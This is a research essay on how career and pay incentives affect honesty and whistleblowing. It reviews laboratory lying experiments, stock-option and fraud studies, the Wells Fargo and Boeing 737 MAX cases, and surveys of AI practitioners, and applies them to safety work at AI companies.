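Contests give people a reason to damage each other's work as well as to exaggerate their own. In a laboratory study by Harbring and Irlenbusch (2011), participants competed for prizes and could spend money on effort or on reducing their rivals' output. They spent more on both when the gap between the prizes was wider, as tournament theory predicts. They did less damage when the instructions called it "sabotage", so at least some of them cared about what they were doing and not only about the money.

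Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm (2010) had students prepare letters and envelopes, then count and grade one another's work. When the best performer won a bonus, students marked their rivals down, and they put in less effort because they expected their rivals to do the same to them. A company that asks colleagues to assess each other for promotion could have the same problem. But a rival's eagerness to find fault with a model is useful for safety, as long as the faults are real.

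### Bankers and the coin toss

Pay might also affect honesty indirectly, if a highly paid profession develops a culture that tolerates lying for money. Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014), in *Business culture and dishonesty in the banking industry*, recruited 128 employees of a large international bank. They asked some about their work, such as which bank they worked for, and others about unrelated things, such as how much television they watched. Everyone then tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results. Each reported win paid about $20, but only if the person's total at least matched that of a randomly chosen participant in an earlier trial.

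Nobody could tell whether a particular banker had lied, but an honest group should win about half its coin tosses. Bankers who had answered questions unrelated to work reported winning 51.6%, and those who had answered questions about work reported winning 58.2%. Cohn and colleagues estimated that 26% of the bankers asked about work cheated. Questions about work had no significant effect on 133 people from other industries, and questions about banks had no significant effect on 222 students.

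Cohn and colleagues' experiment is better evidence about culture than about pay. Thinking about work had about the same effect on traders and asset managers as on support staff, who are less exposed to competitive bonuses. If it made bankers dishonest by reminding them of these bonuses, the effect should have been larger among traders and asset managers. Bankers who had been thinking about work also agreed more strongly that social status depends mainly on financial success, and people who agreed with this reported more winning tosses.

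Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019), in *Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*, ran nearly the same test on 620 bankers in the Asia Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East, with a top prize of about $140 instead of $200. Both groups seem to have cheated a little, but asking them about work made no significant difference to how much they cheated. The Asia Pacific group was almost five times as large as the original group, so an effect of 6.6 percentage points would very probably have shown up there.

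The two results may both be right, because the banks were different. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019), Rahwan's team approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed to take part. Cohn's team replied that the bank in the original study had been through several high-profile legal disputes, and that banks with a history of misconduct were probably less willing to be tested (Ritter, *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest*, 2019). Rahwan's team had raised the same possibility. An AI company that volunteered its staff for such a test would probably expect them to do well.

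Cohn's team never claimed that bankers in general are dishonest. According to a University of Zurich summary of the original study, only a random sample of the whole industry could establish that. In contrast to that study, Huber and Huber (2020), in *Bad bankers no more*, found that finance professionals were more honest when the instructions described a financial situation than when they described an abstract one. The 415 participants had to report one of two numbers, and telling the truth would cost them money.

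Rahwan and colleagues let some of the bankers at the Asia Pacific bank win money for charity instead of for themselves. The number of winning tosses these bankers reported did not differ significantly from the number reported by those playing for themselves, though the difference was close to significant (p = 0.073). Some people who join AI companies out of a sense of mission may likewise be as willing to lie for a good cause as for their own benefit, and taking away their shares wouldn't stop them.

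### How much people lie, and whether larger sums matter

Most people in these experiments turn down most of the money they could get by lying. *Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 90 studies in which more than 44,000 people in 47 countries privately tossed a coin, rolled a die or did something similar, and were paid according to what they reported. If heads pays a dollar and tails nothing, honest people will average 50 cents, and people who care only about money will average a dollar. On that scale participants averaged about 62 cents, so they gave up roughly three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying.

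This is strong evidence against the view that people will do whatever pays. It doesn't rule out the claim about AI companies, which would be true if even a few people in key positions gave in to the incentives. We would see an average of 62 cents if about a quarter of the people who tossed tails said "heads".

Abeler and colleagues also found that larger sums made almost no difference to how much people lied, though the most anyone could gain ranged from a few cents to $50. They scored lying on a scale from 0, if a group earned what an honest group would, to 1, if everyone claimed the maximum. The average score was 0.234. Each extra dollar at stake raised the score by 0.003 in comparisons between groups in the same study, and lowered it by 0.005 in comparisons between studies.

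By contrast, Gerlach, Teodorescu and Hertwig (2019) found in *The Truth About Lies* that the size of the reward did affect dishonesty across 565 experiments. These covered a wider range of tasks, including puzzles that people mark themselves and games in which one player can mislead another about which option pays more. They also found substantial signs of publication bias, which means that studies with striking results were more likely to be published, so the averages may be inaccurate.

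Data Colada, a blog on which behavioural scientists check published research, objected to averaging the studies at all, arguing that even those in which people simply toss a coin in private differ too much to combine. If that is right, we shouldn't put much weight on the 62 cents either. The objection applies less to comparisons within a single study, where researchers can change the stakes and keep everything else the same.

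An experiment by Kajackaite and Gneezy (2017) may explain why studies disagree about whether larger rewards increase lying. Some participants reported a die roll. Others thought of a number before rolling and then said whether they had guessed right, so nobody could check whether they were lying. Larger rewards led to more lying in the guessing game but not when participants reported the roll, where fear of exposure may have deterred them.

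In experiments with over 1,600 people, Abeler and colleagues found that participants lied less when the researchers could see the true result. Participants also lied more when a lie would look plausible. As the chance of drawing a winning ticket rose from 10% to 60%, the estimated share of people who lied about a losing one rose by almost 30 percentage points. The best explanation was that people want both to be honest and to look honest. An engineer might therefore find it easier to falsely report that a model passed a test when everyone expects it to pass.

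Release decisions usually involve several people, and groups may respond to money more than individuals do. *Collaborative Dishonesty*, a meta-analysis of experiments with nearly 11,000 participants, found that groups lied more when financial incentives were high and less when lying would harm someone outside the group. Members of a group also tended to behave alike over repeated rounds.

### Stock pay and reporting fraud

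In all these experiments, being dishonest meant saying something false, whereas an employee with a lot of shares may only need to keep quiet. Researchers have studied silence mostly with written scenarios, partly to explain why company records link stock options to fewer whistleblowing complaints.

In an experiment by Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), managers were less inclined to report fraud if they could sell their stock immediately than if its sale was restricted. Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, in *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, quoted the explanation that managers who are free to sell may prefer to do so before anyone blows the whistle and the price falls.

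This result may not ease the worry that unvested shares keep AI staff quiet, because the experiment was about fraud. A fraud usually hurts shareholders more the longer it continues, so people who can't sell their shares have a reason to stop it early. A dangerous AI release might mostly hurt people who own no shares, and a public warning could lower the share price before an employee can sell. In that case, restricted stock would give her a reason to stay silent.

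Scheetz and colleagues ran an experiment, described in a draft under revision, with 211 people who had received stock options. Participants read about a department manager who discovers that a superior is disguising expenses as assets to inflate profits. The manager gets about 80% of yearly pay in options. In some versions the manager could exercise a quarter of these the next day, and in others not for four years. The purchase price for a $30 share also varied between $20, which made the options worth something, and $40, which made them worth nothing yet.

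Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to report the fraud through an anonymous hotline. The average was 6.04 when the options were valuable and about to vest, and 5.80 when they were worthless and years away. In the other two versions it was about 5.4, judging from the overall averages. This evidence suggests that having valuable options about to vest doesn't make people keep quiet about fraud. Scheetz and colleagues also found no significant difference between the option holders, who averaged 5.69, and a comparison group of 216 salaried employees, who averaged 5.85. However, 57% of the comparison group had held stock options at some point, which weakens the comparison.

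These answers probably make people look braver than they are. Participants risked nothing by ticking a box, and the hotline was anonymous, so they had little reason to imagine being fired and losing their options. An AI engineer with several million dollars in unvested shares may fear that most. Participants were surprisingly frank about insider trading. Of those whose options were about to vest, 65% said they would sell their stock after discovering the fraud, and when asked whether they realised this was insider trading, 85% said they did.

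### Honesty pledges

If people lie less when honesty is on their minds, a company might get better conduct cheaply by having staff sign a pledge. The best-known evidence for this idea came from a 2012 paper in which Shu, Mazar, Gino, Ariely and Bazerman reported that people were more truthful if they signed a form at the top, before filling it in, than at the bottom. Their evidence included the mileage that thousands of customers had reported to a car insurer. In 2020 the same researchers, with two colleagues, published six further experiments in which signing first made no difference. The next year Data Colada's writers showed that someone had fabricated the insurance data, and the journal retracted the 2012 paper.

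The retracted paper was about where people sign, and a later study found that some honesty pledges do reduce cheating. Zickfeld and colleagues (2025) tested 21 honesty oaths on 21,506 people in Britain and the United States, who earned money and then declared it for tax in an online game. Ten of the oaths significantly improved compliance, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points, and the best nearly halved evasion. The others had no clear effect, and experts were poor at predicting which oaths would work best.

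The wording of the oath matters, so a company would have to test whether its own pledge works. The participants also took the oath immediately before the decision, whereas an engineer who signs a code of conduct in her first week may have forgotten it by the time she reports a test result two years later. A short statement on the test report itself, in which she confirms that she has included every run, would be closer to the experiment.

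### From a coin toss to millions in shares

These experiments are good evidence that people don't become much more dishonest when a prize goes from $5 to $50, but they provide very little evidence about sums that would change someone's life. The largest prizes were around $200, and an AI engineer may have $4 million in unvested shares. Extending the trend to such sums gives implausible results. If each extra dollar raised the lying score by 0.003, everyone would lie as much as possible once the stakes rose by about $255, and if each dollar lowered it by 0.005, lying would disappear after a rise of $47.

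Unvested shares also differ from a prize because an employee may already think of them as hers, and may have chosen a house she can afford only if they vest. Schindler and Pfattheicher (2017) found that people misreported more to avoid losing money than to gain the same amount, so experiments with prizes may understate the temptation to be dishonest to keep unvested shares.

In other ways, lying is easier in the laboratory than at work. Participants are anonymous, will never see the researchers again, and usually take money from a research budget, which hardly feels like hurting anyone. An engineer, by contrast, has colleagues who may rerun her test and a reputation that will follow her to her next job. Gerlach and colleagues found more dishonesty in laboratory studies than in field studies. The laboratory tasks are still informative, since several studies have found that people who cheat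 in them are also more likely to break rules elsewhere.

A participant also knows when she is lying, because the coin shows either heads or tails. Safety results are seldom so clear. An engineer who leaves out a bad run may have some reason to think it was faulty, and she can make many such small choices over several months without ever telling what she would call a lie. Repetition alone doesn't seem to make people less honest, since participants who reported up to 50 times were, if anything, slightly more honest. But they repeated the same simple task, which left no room for a gradual change in what counted as a fair report.

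Even a low rate of dishonesty could matter if a release depends on many people. Suppose ten engineers each report on a different part of a model, and each has a 10% chance of distorting the result. If they act independently, there is a 65% chance that at least one report is distorted. If they influence each other, as group members did in the experiments, more releases will have no distorted reports, but releases that have one will tend to have several. The colleague who should have caught the first distorted report may have distorted her own.

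## Company records from finance and aviation

Company records cover employees who could lose a career or a fortune, unlike participants in laboratory experiments, so they come closer to the pressures on AI staff. But the companies did not assign these employees to pay schemes at random, which makes it harder to tell whether the pay caused the conduct.

### Stock options and silence about fraud

An employee who reports that her company is inflating its profits will probably lower the share price and the value of her own stock options. Managers who understand this might grant extra options to keep people quiet. Call, Kedia and Rajgopal looked for signs of this in *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (2016), which covers 663 American companies whose shareholders had sued them over misreporting between 1996 and 2011. They measured the options each company granted to employees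 below senior management as a percentage of all its shares. Posner, who writes about securities law for the law firm Cooley, summarised the results.

| Companies | Options granted to ordinary staff, as a share of all stock |
|---|---|
| Accused companies, before the misreporting | 2.17% |
| Accused companies, during it | 2.49% |
| Accused companies, after it became public | 1.67% |
| Comparison companies | 1.62% |
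| Accused companies where an employee blew the whistle | 1.37% |
| Accused companies where no employee did | 2.44% |

The last two averages presumably cover a slightly different set of cases, since both are below the 2.49% for accused companies as a whole. Where nobody blew the whistle, staff had received 78% more options, and the options they already held covered 6.14% of the company's stock, compared with 3.47% where someone did. Nearly all these cases predate the main reward programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which began in August 2011, so most employees had little to gain by reporting.

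Call and colleagues concluded that companies use stock options to discourage whistleblowing, but called their evidence "circumstantial" because they couldn't observe why any employee spoke up or stayed silent. In a discussion in the same journal issue, Sloan (2016) agreed that the evidence was largely circumstantial and found it puzzling in several respects.

Sloan offered two reasons, other than buying employees' silence, why a company might misreport and grant a lot of options at the same time. A company that is short of cash may make its accounts look better to reassure lenders, and pay its staff in options because it can't afford higher salaries. Or the false accounts may have pushed the share price too high, making stock a cheap way to pay people.

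Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, tested both ideas on 9,508 company-years of data from 2004 to 2016, in a sample that was not limited to companies accused of fraud. When ordinary staff held more options, companies did more to inflate their reported earnings, such as by offering customers overly generous credit or overproducing to lower the cost of each unit. Neither a cash shortage nor an inflated share price explained the link, although companies did seem to grant more options in years when they were short of cash, as Sloan had suggested. The link was stronger at companies with fewer employees and weaker at those with more independent boards.

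This only partly supports Call and colleagues, because Holderness and colleagues studied earnings, not whistleblowing. They also couldn't tell whether executives or ordinary staff were responsible for the earnings manipulation.

The weakest part of the original argument is the motive it attributes to managers. Accused companies were already granting 2.17% before the misreporting began, so if the comparison companies' grants were fairly steady, more than half of the gap between the two groups existed before there was any fraud to hide. The evidence that options keep employees quiet is stronger, because Sloan's two explanations can account for generous grants but not for why whistleblowers were rarer where the grants were largest.

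Other differences between companies might explain the gap. A large company has more people who could report a fraud and usually grants options over a smaller fraction of its stock, so size alone could produce some of it. The study may also understate the effect of options, because every fraud in the sample eventually came to light, and options may have kept others hidden for good. On balance, the finding is suggestive. It matters for AI companies even if no manager meant to buy silence, because equity granted for ordinary reasons could still keep employees quiet.

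### What employees lose by reporting, and what they can gain

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles on each case to identify who first revealed it. Employees did so in 27 cases, more often than either auditors or the SEC.

Of these employees whose names became public, 82% said that the company had fired them, forced them to quit or significantly changed their duties. The paper gives the share who hid their identity as 45% in one place and 37% in another. The lower figure fits the other percentages and would mean that 14 of 17 named employees said they were punished in one of these ways. The group is small, and the result relies on the employees' own accounts. Some may have been fired first and then reported the company in revenge.

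The 82% could also understate the risk of retaliation, since people who expected the worst had the most reason to stay silent. Several who did come forward said they wouldn't do it again.

Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, in *How Costly is Whistleblowing?*, found milder consequences in a much larger sample of up to 1,168 people. All had sued under the False Claims Act, an American law that lets an individual take a company to court for defrauding the government and keep part of the money recovered. According to their lawsuits, only 21% escaped retaliation, and employers fired more than a third. But among 89 whose careers the researchers could trace online, the average person found a new job within about a year, and 52% found one at least as good as the old one. The whistleblowers' incomes, estimated crudely from the neighbourhoods they lived in, stayed 7% to 9% below those of similar colleagues.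 Ordinary staff suffered most of the harm, and senior managers lost little.

Dyck and colleagues used the same law to test whether money affects reporting. A successful claimant keeps 15% to 30% of what the government recovers, and the three whose cases had settled received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million. These rewards are available mainly in industries that sell to the government, especially healthcare. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare and 14% of those elsewhere. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how heavily each industry was regulated and how many layers of management its companies had. Weak lawsuits were no more common in healthcare, so the rewards don't seem to have attracted many false claims.

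This is fairly good evidence that money influences whether people speak up. It also raises another doubt about the options study. If healthcare companies grant fewer options than, say, software companies, the rewards may explain some of the extra whistleblowing at companies with small grants.

AI staff are more likely to face a penalty for speaking up than a reward. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied the effect of such a penalty through a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes one group's circumstances much as a researcher would. American states set their own unemployment benefits and have sometimes raised them sharply. Higher benefits mean that losing a job costs a worker less, but they don't change her conscience or the hazards at her workplace.

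After large increases in state unemployment benefits, employees filed more complaints with the workplace safety regulator. The regulator also recorded more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the additional complaints were valid. The effect came mainly from companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations and weak internal controls. We would expect this pattern if fear of dismissal had been keeping employees from complaining. If the benefit increases had coincided with another change in the state's economy that caused the effect, complaints should have risen at well-run companies too.

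This is the best evidence in the business records that a career incentive changes what people do. Under the rule that an employee speaks up if M + E > p × L, the increases lowered L and left the other terms roughly unchanged, and more people spoke up.

The workers had some advantages that an AI engineer lacks. Someone who reports an unguarded machine may be protecting herself from injury, and she can call an agency whose job is to inspect it. Unemployment benefits in most states come to a few hundred dollars a week, which would mean little to an engineer with $4 million in unvested shares. But if modest benefits were enough to change what these workers did, the prospect of losing $4 million could plausibly change what the engineer does.

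### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, shows how sales targets and the fear of dismissal can lead thousands of employees to deceive customers. In September 2016 regulators fined the bank $185 million, according to 6abc's *Wells Fargo details sales scandal findings* (2017). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts that customers may not have authorised, and that staff may have funded by moving customers' money without permission. That number is an upper limit on the fake accounts. The settlements also revealed that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 people for breaking its sales rules.

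Wells Fargo's independent directors hired a law firm to investigate the bank's sales practices, and the firm conducted 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. The resulting *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) describes a retail division that saw itself as a chain of shops. Managers tracked each employee's sales on a scorecard that the division updated daily, and some called their branches several times a day to check progress. A campaign called Jump into January set higher daily targets for the month, and bankers drew up lists of friends and relatives to sell to.

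In early 2012, a banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a bonus of $250 a quarter, and one who averaged 13 could earn $800. The difference is less than $10 per working day, which seems too little to risk a job for. Fear of losing the job was probably a stronger motive. After 2010 the bank also tied performance ratings to sales, so an employee who missed the target could lose the bonus and get a bad review. Witnesses said managers sometimes moved or dismissed people for missing targets, though the investigators didn't establish how often. Employees who had broken the rules mostly blamed sales pressure, and less often the bonuses.

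Promotions made the problem worse because successful sellers became managers while they were still inexperienced, having learned that the bank valued sales. Pam Conboy took Arizona from last place to first in the regional sales rankings within two years, and the head of the division held her up as a model. Meanwhile, some Arizona managers were teaching branches to sell customers several accounts at once, whether or not the customers needed them.

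The bank tried to measure quality by tracking the share of new accounts that customers had funded with a real deposit. In 2010 it began cutting district managers' bonuses if that share was below 85%. Some employees responded by moving a customer's money from one account to another so that the customer appeared to have funded both. An AI company that ties bonuses to launches and then adds a minimum safety score could have the same problem if the people who want to launch can also influence the score.

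Account quality worsened as the targets became harder to meet. The share of funded accounts fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then rose above 95% by 2016. The recovery began when the bank slowed the growth of its targets, but by then the bank was also watching its staff more closely, so we can't tell how much each change contributed. California and Arizona, where some managers pushed hardest, had far more suspect accounts per employee than other states. If dishonest individuals were the only cause, they would have to have been concentrated in those two states.

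The directors' account calls for some caution because they were investigating their own company. *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), a post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, described the analysis as only nominally independent. The directors had an interest in concluding that managers had caused the problem and kept the board uninformed.

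In August 2004, an investigator at Wells Fargo wrote a memo about staff who faked or manipulated sales. Cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 that year, and the investigator wrote, "The incentive to cheat is based on the fear of losing their jobs." He or she recommended that the bank reduce or abolish sales targets and stop threatening to dismiss people who missed them. Two other banks had revised their incentive schemes and then had to dismiss far fewer people. The memo reached the chief auditor and a senior employment lawyer, but there is no evidence that it went any higher. The bank kept product sales targets for another 12 years.

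Carrie Tolstedt, who ran Wells Fargo's retail division, seems to have understood the danger of sales targets. In a 2004 email she wrote that a bank that rewards its staff for daily sales alone is "asking for trouble". John Stumpf, the chief executive, kept insisting that the overwhelming majority of employees behaved properly. He may well have been right, but the targets could still have caused the others to misbehave. In 2012 the bank's auditors decided that the bonus plans were adequately balanced, based mainly on reading the plans. They didn't ask any bankers how the plans worked in practice.

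Some former Wells Fargo employees told reporters that the bank had punished them for reporting misconduct. The bank's directors said their lawyers had found no pattern of retaliation, but the review was unfinished and only three of the 11 former employees the lawyers approached agreed to talk. The bank's outside employment lawyers had also gone through files on 885 people and flagged eight as concerning.

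### Engineers who certify their employer's aircraft

The pressure at Boeing fell on people whose job was to protect the public, rather than on salespeople as at Wells Fargo. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, lets some Boeing employees check on its behalf that aircraft meet its safety rules. The FAA relies on these employees' judgment, but Boeing pays them and decides whether to promote them.

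Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of faulty readings from a single sensor. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure after an 18-month investigation, includes an internal Boeing survey from a whistleblower. Boeing conducted the survey in November 2016, at the height of the MAX's certification.

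More than 520 of the Boeing employees who did certification work answered the survey, and 39% said they had experienced what they saw as undue pressure. Of those, 80% could recall more than one occasion. A letter from DeFazio and Larsen, the congressmen who led the inquiry, added that 29% of respondents worried about what would happen if they reported it. Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told the committee that 97% understood how to report undue pressure, and said that competitive pressure never took priority over safety. The 29% and 97% figures are compatible, since employees may know how to report pressure and still be afraid to.

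The survey measured whether people felt pressure, not whether they gave in to it. The causes they named included heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion about their dual role, none of which is a career incentive. The link to careers is clearer in an FAA case from the same period involving a different aircraft, the 787. According to Insurance Journal's *Boeing Facing $1.25M Fine by FAA for Undue Pressure on Safety Oversight* (2020), the FAA alleged that at least four managers at a South Carolina factory had put undue pressure on certifying staff by harassing them to inspect aircraft faster and threatening to replace them. After one "highly qualified" manager reported the pressure, Boeing declined to interview the manager for a promotion. Boeing said it had investigated the allegations, disclosed them to the FAA and taken corrective action.

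Boeing later changed who manages the certifying staff. In the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, finished in February 2024, outside experts found that the change had reduced opportunities for retaliation but not removed them, since managers could still punish people through their salary or layoff ranking. Some employees told the panel they had missed an expected raise after bringing up safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. Boeing said it strictly prohibits retaliation.

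The union SPEEA (2024) described two certifying engineers who stood by their judgment under heavy pressure from Boeing and then received performance reviews that damaged their careers. The pressure has continued since the restructuring. The FAA (2025) found that a Boeing employee had pressed a certifying colleague to sign off a 737 MAX in time for its delivery date, although the colleague had already decided the aircraft didn't meet the standards.

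It is much harder to show that this pressure helped cause the crashes. According to the aviation site AirInsight, the committee documented several instances in which certifying employees failed to give the FAA important information, including some in which the employee had raised the concern inside Boeing. That pattern fits the claim about career incentives. But the committee also blamed mistaken assumptions about how quickly pilots would respond, and an engineer who sincerely shared those assumptions would have approved the design without any pressure. The survey answers don't show who felt pressured over MCAS.

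In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory that built the MAX, warned the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers were skipping established procedures to keep to the schedule, and recommended halting the production line. Pierson recalled saying that the military would stop in such circumstances and being told, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing kept increasing production, and Pierson retired early that August. The committee found no evidence that the specific production problems contributed to either crash. Boeing's records are therefore strong evidence that certifying staff had career reasons to give way to pressure, but weaker evidence that doing so caused any deaths.

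### Which features AI companies share

Boeing's certifying engineers were in the position closest to that of AI staff. People who test a frontier model for dangerous abilities usually work for the company that wants to release it, which also sets their pay. Boeing's engineers, however, had written standards to apply and a formal duty to a regulator, which could fine the company for pressuring them. Most AI testers are worse off in this respect because they have no comparable legal position, and a manager who urges them to hurry generally commits no offence.

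In most of these cases the company had broken a specific rule. It is illegal to invent profits or to open an account in a customer's name without permission. An engineer at an AI company who thinks that four weeks of testing were needed, and that one week was reckless, may have no law to cite. Without one, a regulator is less likely to act on her report, the law is less likely to protect her if her employer retaliates, and she will find it easier to persuade herself that nothing is wrong. The lack of clear rules also makes AI companies harder to study, because researchers can count lawsuits and recorded violations but not reckless decisions that were legal.

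The difference is smaller where a company has made a promise or a factual claim. A listed AI company that misleads investors about the safety of its models could face the same sort of lawsuit as the companies in the options study. Following the rules may also not be enough. Both Boeing and the FAA suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had complied with the regulations.

AI staff differ most from Wells Fargo's branch employees in how easily they can find other work. Between 2011 and 2015, at least 30% of the bank's retail staff left in any 12-month period, and one witness recalled that Tolstedt believed there were always people willing to replace them. Sought-after AI researchers have little reason to fear unemployment, so the results on unemployment benefits and sales targets apply better to junior staff, contractors and people whose visas depend on their job. The options study is more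 relevant to senior researchers, because a new employer can replace a salary more easily than several years of appreciated shares.

Employees who can leave easily aren't necessarily more likely to warn the public. Dyck and colleagues observed that the safest course for an employee who discovers a fraud is to change jobs quickly and say nothing. An AI researcher can do that within weeks, though a bank teller with few other prospects may be unable to. The researcher keeps her reputation and stops taking part in work she considers dangerous, but the company goes ahead with the release and has one fewer employee who objects to it.

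## Interviews and surveys of people who build AI

Company records may show that an employee resigned or skipped a test, but they seldom show why, so researchers have asked people who work with AI what stops them from acting responsibly. Most respondents work on ordinary software outside the frontier companies, and they talk more about biased or inaccurate output than about catastrophe. They know about pressures that nobody outside their team would notice, but they may misjudge how much those pressures affected them.

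### Ethics staff without much authority

Many technology companies have published principles for responsible AI. Organisational researchers use the term "decoupling" for a gap between an organisation's stated principles and what its staff do from day to day. For instance, a company might promise to check every product for racial bias and then schedule no time for the check. This can happen without anyone lying, since the executives may have meant the promise and the engineers who broke it may never have read it.

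Rakova, Yang, Cramer and Chowdhury (2021) interviewed 26 industry practitioners about efforts to make AI more responsible. They found that career incentives were one of several causes of decoupling, the gap between a company's stated policies and its practice. The practitioners commonly described companies that acted only under outside pressure, made nobody clearly accountable for preventing harm, and rewarded employees for other work.

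Ali, Christin, Smart and Katila (2023) interviewed people who promoted ethics inside technology companies. Their employers organised work around product launches and set goals as metrics, which ethics work rarely improved. This is very close to the multitask problem, since employers could easily count launches but not prevented harms. Teams also reorganised so often that ethics staff kept losing the contacts they relied on. Ethics staff had little formal backing, so they took a personal risk whenever they raised a problem, and the risk was greater for those from marginalised groups.

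Widder and colleagues (2023) surveyed and interviewed software engineers about their ethical concerns, which ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Even engineers in fairly powerful positions often couldn't get their concerns resolved. Some held back because they needed the money or because their immigration status depended on the job.

These accounts support the claim about career incentives, but they come mainly from people who wanted to do the right thing and felt that others were hindering them. A frustrated ethics specialist can't see her colleagues' motives. She may well think they care only about their bonuses, but they might explain themselves differently.

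### What product managers say

The colleague who obstructed ethics work was often a product manager, who decides what a software team builds and in what order. Ethics staff spent much of their time bargaining with product managers for resources, and engineers saw product managers as the people they had to convince. For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 product managers in the United States, most of them at technology companies, and then surveyed 303 people in product-related jobs in several countries.

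The managers didn't think they had the power others attributed to them. They saw their job as upholding standards set by senior leaders, and they relied on other teams to notice ethical problems. If someone raised a concern, the managers often passed the decision up to their own bosses. So an engineer may wait for the product manager to act on a problem, while the product manager assumes the ethics team has already looked into it. A company could release a harmful product this way even if nobody involved stood to gain from it.

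One interviewee, whom Smith and colleagues call Danny, didn't know his company's AI principles and looked them up on Google during the interview. This is a simple case of decoupling, and it's hard to attribute to Danny's pay. A short training course might have solved the problem.

Other interviewees did talk about rewards. One, called Jack, said employees look at their targets, which are all about "growth, growth, growth and speed, speed, speed". He thought staff would behave differently once management told them it would also measure them on responsibility.

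Smith and colleagues asked every interviewee what specific things they or their team had done to use AI responsibly. Almost all the steps they described were small, such as checking whether web addresses supplied by a chatbot were real or keeping private data out of it. Hardly anyone described a step as drastic as delaying a product. Few of them may ever have faced a decision that called for one, or they may have felt unable to act when they did. The second possibility is more worrying, but it wouldn't show that they feared for their promotions, since a manager can also feel powerless because she lacks authority.

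### Unclear responsibility and missing incentives

In the survey, respondents ticked the obstacles that they or their team had met in trying to use generative AI responsibly.

| Obstacle | Share who ticked it |
|---|---|
| Unclear what "responsibility" looks like | 77% |
| Lack of resources or tools | 46% |
| Lack of training | 39% |
| Lack of incentives | 37% |
| Lack of support | 17% |
| None | 27% |

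The figures of 77% and 27% add up to more than 100%, so either at least 4% of respondents said both that responsibility was unclear and that they had met no obstacles, or the table contains a mistake. This probably doesn't change the order, because the gap between 77% and 37% is large.

Confusion about what to do was therefore a much more common complaint than a lack of reward for doing it. This fits the rival explanation that people misjudge risks because they are honestly uncertain. But 37% is a substantial minority, and in the multitask model a missing reward for care is enough to cause neglect if the employer rewards something else. Respondents also seem to have felt more hurried than afraid. When they rated some obstacles from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), business pressures such as speed to market averaged 3.65, compared with 2.92 for discomfort about raising issues and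 2.59 for concern about being labelled a troublemaker.

Answers to another question suggest that these ratings deserve only limited weight. Respondents also rated how comfortable they felt suggesting more responsible practices to their supervisor. People who called discomfort a serious obstacle should have reported less comfort, but the two answers were almost uncorrelated (−0.02). Respondents may have been thinking of their colleagues when they answered one question and of themselves when they answered the other.

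The respondents also differ greatly from the staff of a frontier AI company. Smith and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid each of them $4. Only about 20% worked in information technology, while 16% worked in manufacturing and 12% in retail. About half were product managers, and nearly a quarter worked in product marketing. Using a chatbot at work was enough to qualify, so some had probably never helped build an AI product. "Using AI responsibly" might mean keeping a customer's details out of ChatGPT, which is much simpler than deciding whether a model is safe to release.

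### What went with responsible practice

Smith and colleagues also looked at where responsible practices were more common. Respondents ticked which of eight practices they followed, from considering data privacy to auditing AI tools. They then ticked which of four conditions existed at their organisation:

- leaders who had expressed commitment to responsible AI
- written principles
- a policy on using generative AI
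- clear incentives for using it responsibly.

The researchers used logistic regression, a method for estimating how a yes-or-no outcome varies with other factors, and reported the results as odds ratios. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 10% chance means odds of 1 to 9. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds are twice as high when a given condition is present, and a ratio of 1 means the odds are the same with or without it.

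The largest odds ratios were around 14. Smith and colleagues describe this as making some practices "up to fourteen times more likely", which exaggerates the effect. If 10% of employees audit their AI tools where leaders have shown no commitment, multiplying the odds by 14 raises that to 61%, about six times as many people. If 50% already did so, the same ratio would raise the figure to 93%, less than double.

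Leadership commitment, written principles and policies were each associated with all eight practices, while clear incentives were associated with only six, and often less strongly. If staff neglected their duties mainly because nobody rewarded them for doing better, we would expect incentives to matter most. The result is some evidence against the claim about career incentives, at least as an explanation of everyday carelessness with AI tools.

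This survey result is weak evidence because the question was about rewards for responsible use, not speed. A company could give a small prize for auditing a model and a promotion for launching it, and its staff could still truthfully tick "clear incentives". Leadership and career incentives are also hard to separate neatly, since employees try to please their bosses. When a chief executive says she cares about safety, an ambitious engineer may conclude that safety work will lead to a promotion.

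The two practices that showed no link with incentives were considering data privacy and making data and decisions transparent to others. Smith and colleagues class both as practices that take few resources and that one person can do alone. The link was strongest for practices that take many resources and need a team, such as audits. Incentive theory can explain this quite well. Reading a chatbot's privacy terms takes a few minutes, which leaves nearly all of an employee's time for the work that an employer rewards, whereas an audit may take weeks. Safety testing at a frontier company is much more like an audit.

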